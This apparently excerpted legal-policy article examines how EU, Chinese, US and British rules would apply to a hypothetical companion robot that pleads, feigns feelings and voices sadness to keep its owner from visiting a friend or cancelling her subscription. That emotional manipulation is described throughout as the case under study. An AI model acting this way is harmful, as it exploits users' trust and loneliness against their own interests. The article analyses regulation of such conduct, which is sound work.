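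The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets the bans. The Commission notes that the guidelines are not binding and that the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final word. The German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, adds in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually.

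To apply the ban on manipulation to the companion robot that talks its owner out of visiting a friend, a regulator would have to establish all of the following:

1. **The robot uses an AI system.** The Act covers software in a physical machine as well as in an app. It does not cover software that only follows rules written by people. A robot that has learned when to plead is therefore covered, but one that recites the same line whenever the front door opens may not be.
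2. **It uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.** The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that subliminal techniques may use stimuli too brief or subtle to notice, which does not describe a plea that the owner can hear. The claim to have been looking forward to the evening is easier to classify as deceptive, at least for those who think that a robot's professed feelings can deceive.
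3. **The aim or the effect is to distort her behaviour materially**, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision. The guidelines distinguish this from lawful persuasion. A reminder that it is icy outside would normally be lawful persuasion if it were true.
4. **She makes a decision that she would not otherwise have made.** The robot's own records could be the best evidence for this. If she stays in far more often when it sounds sad, the plea probably makes a difference, unless the robot mostly used that voice on rainy evenings.
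5. **The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.** One missed visit would hardly qualify. Months of missed visits that left her isolated and depressed might.

The word "purposefully" makes the Act harder to apply if nobody at the company planned the plea. But the Act also applies where distortion is only the effect, and according to its preamble, the provider need not have intended significant harm. A company would struggle to call sad pleas accidental if it left them in place after learning from its data that they kept people at home. BEUC still considers the definition of these techniques too uncertain to be much use against companion products.

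BEUC also argues that the requirement of significant harm often excludes psychological harm, and wants the Act to recognise dependency and emotional manipulation even without physical injury. This may overstate the gap, since the preamble mentions serious effects on psychological health and financial interests, and harm that builds up over time. Proof is likely to be the greater problem, because a regulator would have to separate the robot's effect on the owner from the effects of illness, bereavement or the loneliness that led her to rent it.

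The plea on the cancellation page may cause financial harm. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI* reports that the guidelines prohibit using AI to trick people into spending money, including by making substantial financial commitments. An extra month's rent might not count as substantial, but several years' rent could.

The ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not require a manipulative or deceptive technique, but it protects fewer people. It covers vulnerabilities due to "age, disability or a specific social or economic situation", as quoted by the law firm Wiggin. According to another firm's summary, Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission interprets vulnerability broadly, including emotional and cognitive susceptibility. The vulnerability must still stem from one of the listed causes. The ban would clearly cover the robot's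 owner if she had dementia, but probably not if she were a healthy 45-year-old who hated to disappoint the robot.

*Ethical and Legal complexities of regulating companion chatbots* identifies a more general version of this problem. It uses the term "emergent vulnerabilities" for weaknesses that develop during a relationship with a chatbot, and argues that laws based on stable categories of vulnerable people handle them badly. The owner, for example, may have developed her weakness for sad robots only after signing the contract, over months of living with one.

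Children meet the age condition, but harm must also be shown. The guidelines list an AI toy that encourages children to complete increasingly risky challenges as a prohibited product, but they exclude generally beneficial toys and games from the prohibition. A toy that acts dismayed when a child says goodbye falls between these examples, and a regulator would need evidence that it kept children from sleep, school or friends.

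### Emotion recognition, privacy and consumer law in Europe

The AI Act also prohibits employers and schools from using AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data such as faces and voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban does not cover private homes. It could therefore stop a care home's robot from monitoring whether the nurses are unhappy, but it probably wouldn't stop the robot from monitoring the residents.

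Since August 2026, professional operators outside the banned settings have had to tell people when they are using emotion recognition on them. Stricter duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition, were due to begin that month. The EU has postponed them to December 2027, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

It is less clear whether these rules cover a robot that uses the pitch of its owner's voice to predict whether she will comply, without labelling her as sad. The Act's definition of emotion recognition includes inferring "intentions" as well as emotions, so a regulator could argue that the definition covers this prediction. The manufacturer could answer that a statistical link between pitch and compliance reveals neither intentions nor emotions.

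Data protection law applies at home, and it has already been used against a companion product. In May 2025, Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, the company behind Replika, €5 million. According to BEUC, the authority fined Luka because it had no legal basis for processing users' data, an inadequate privacy policy and poor age checks. The authority did not fine Luka for emotional manipulation, so a company could correct all three faults and still keep a chatbot that makes its users feel guilty for leaving.

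European consumer law prohibits misleading and aggressive sales practices whether or not they involve AI, so it could cover the scripted robot that may fall outside the AI Act. It applies much more clearly to the plea on the cancellation page than to the plea at the front door, because cancelling is a decision about a contract and visiting a friend is not. BEUC considers these rules outdated for digital products. It wants the planned Digital Fairness Act to ban exploitative personalisation and features designed to be addictive. It also wants it to be easier for victims to prove their case and claim compensation for psychological harm.

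### Rules in China, the United States and Britain

China has gone further in regulating emotional pressure. Its rules on humanlike AI interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. Shortly before, the South China Morning Post reported that ByteDance and Alibaba were withdrawing some of their products (*ByteDance and Alibaba to disable humanlike AI custom agents as new rules loom*, July 2026). The draft rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China published for comment in December 2025, covered products that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with people through text, images, sound or video. A talking companion robot fits that description.

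Two provisions of the draft addressed the subscription robot almost directly. One prohibited using emotional traps to lead users into unreasonable decisions. The other required emotional companionship services to give users an easy way to leave and not obstruct them. Unlike the EU's ban on manipulation, this rule did not require proof of significant harm. The draft also required a reminder to take a break after two hours of continuous use.

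American state laws focus on suicide and on reminding people that they are talking to a machine. New York's law on AI companions, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to tell users at regular intervals that they are not communicating with a human. California's law, in force since January 2026, has similar rules, with extra protection for minors, and allows injured users to sue. An early version of the California bill would have restricted unpredictable rewards that encourage people to keep using a chatbot, but legislators removed that provision.

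California's definition covers AI that converses like a human and can sustain a relationship over many interactions. It excludes simple voice assistants but is not limited to screens, so it appears to include companion robots. Neither state's law prohibits a companion from telling an adult that it will miss her. The reminders that it is a machine may do little for someone who already knows.

The PAUSE Act, a California bill on companion chatbots, would require operators to have a system for dealing with credible signs of a crisis. A State Assembly analysis of the bill describes how these chatbots can create strong attachment and reinforce harmful beliefs. In January 2026, state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year halt to the sale of toys that contain companion chatbots. The halt would prevent such toys from pressuring children to keep playing, but it would also keep harmless and useful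 ones off the market.

Enforcement against a robot maker has so far involved privacy, as it did for the chatbot Replika. In September 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) announced a case against Apitor, which sells programmable toy robots. The FTC alleged that the robots' app had let a third party collect children's locations without their parents' consent. The case did not concern anything the robots said or did to influence the children.

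Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, a public funding body, published five principles of robotics in 2011. Under the fourth, robots should not be "designed in a deceptive way to exploit vulnerable users" and should be recognisable as machines. The principle applies without proof of significant harm, and it covers robots that follow a script. It would rule out a robot designed to plead with lonely customers, but no regulator can fine anyone for breaking it.
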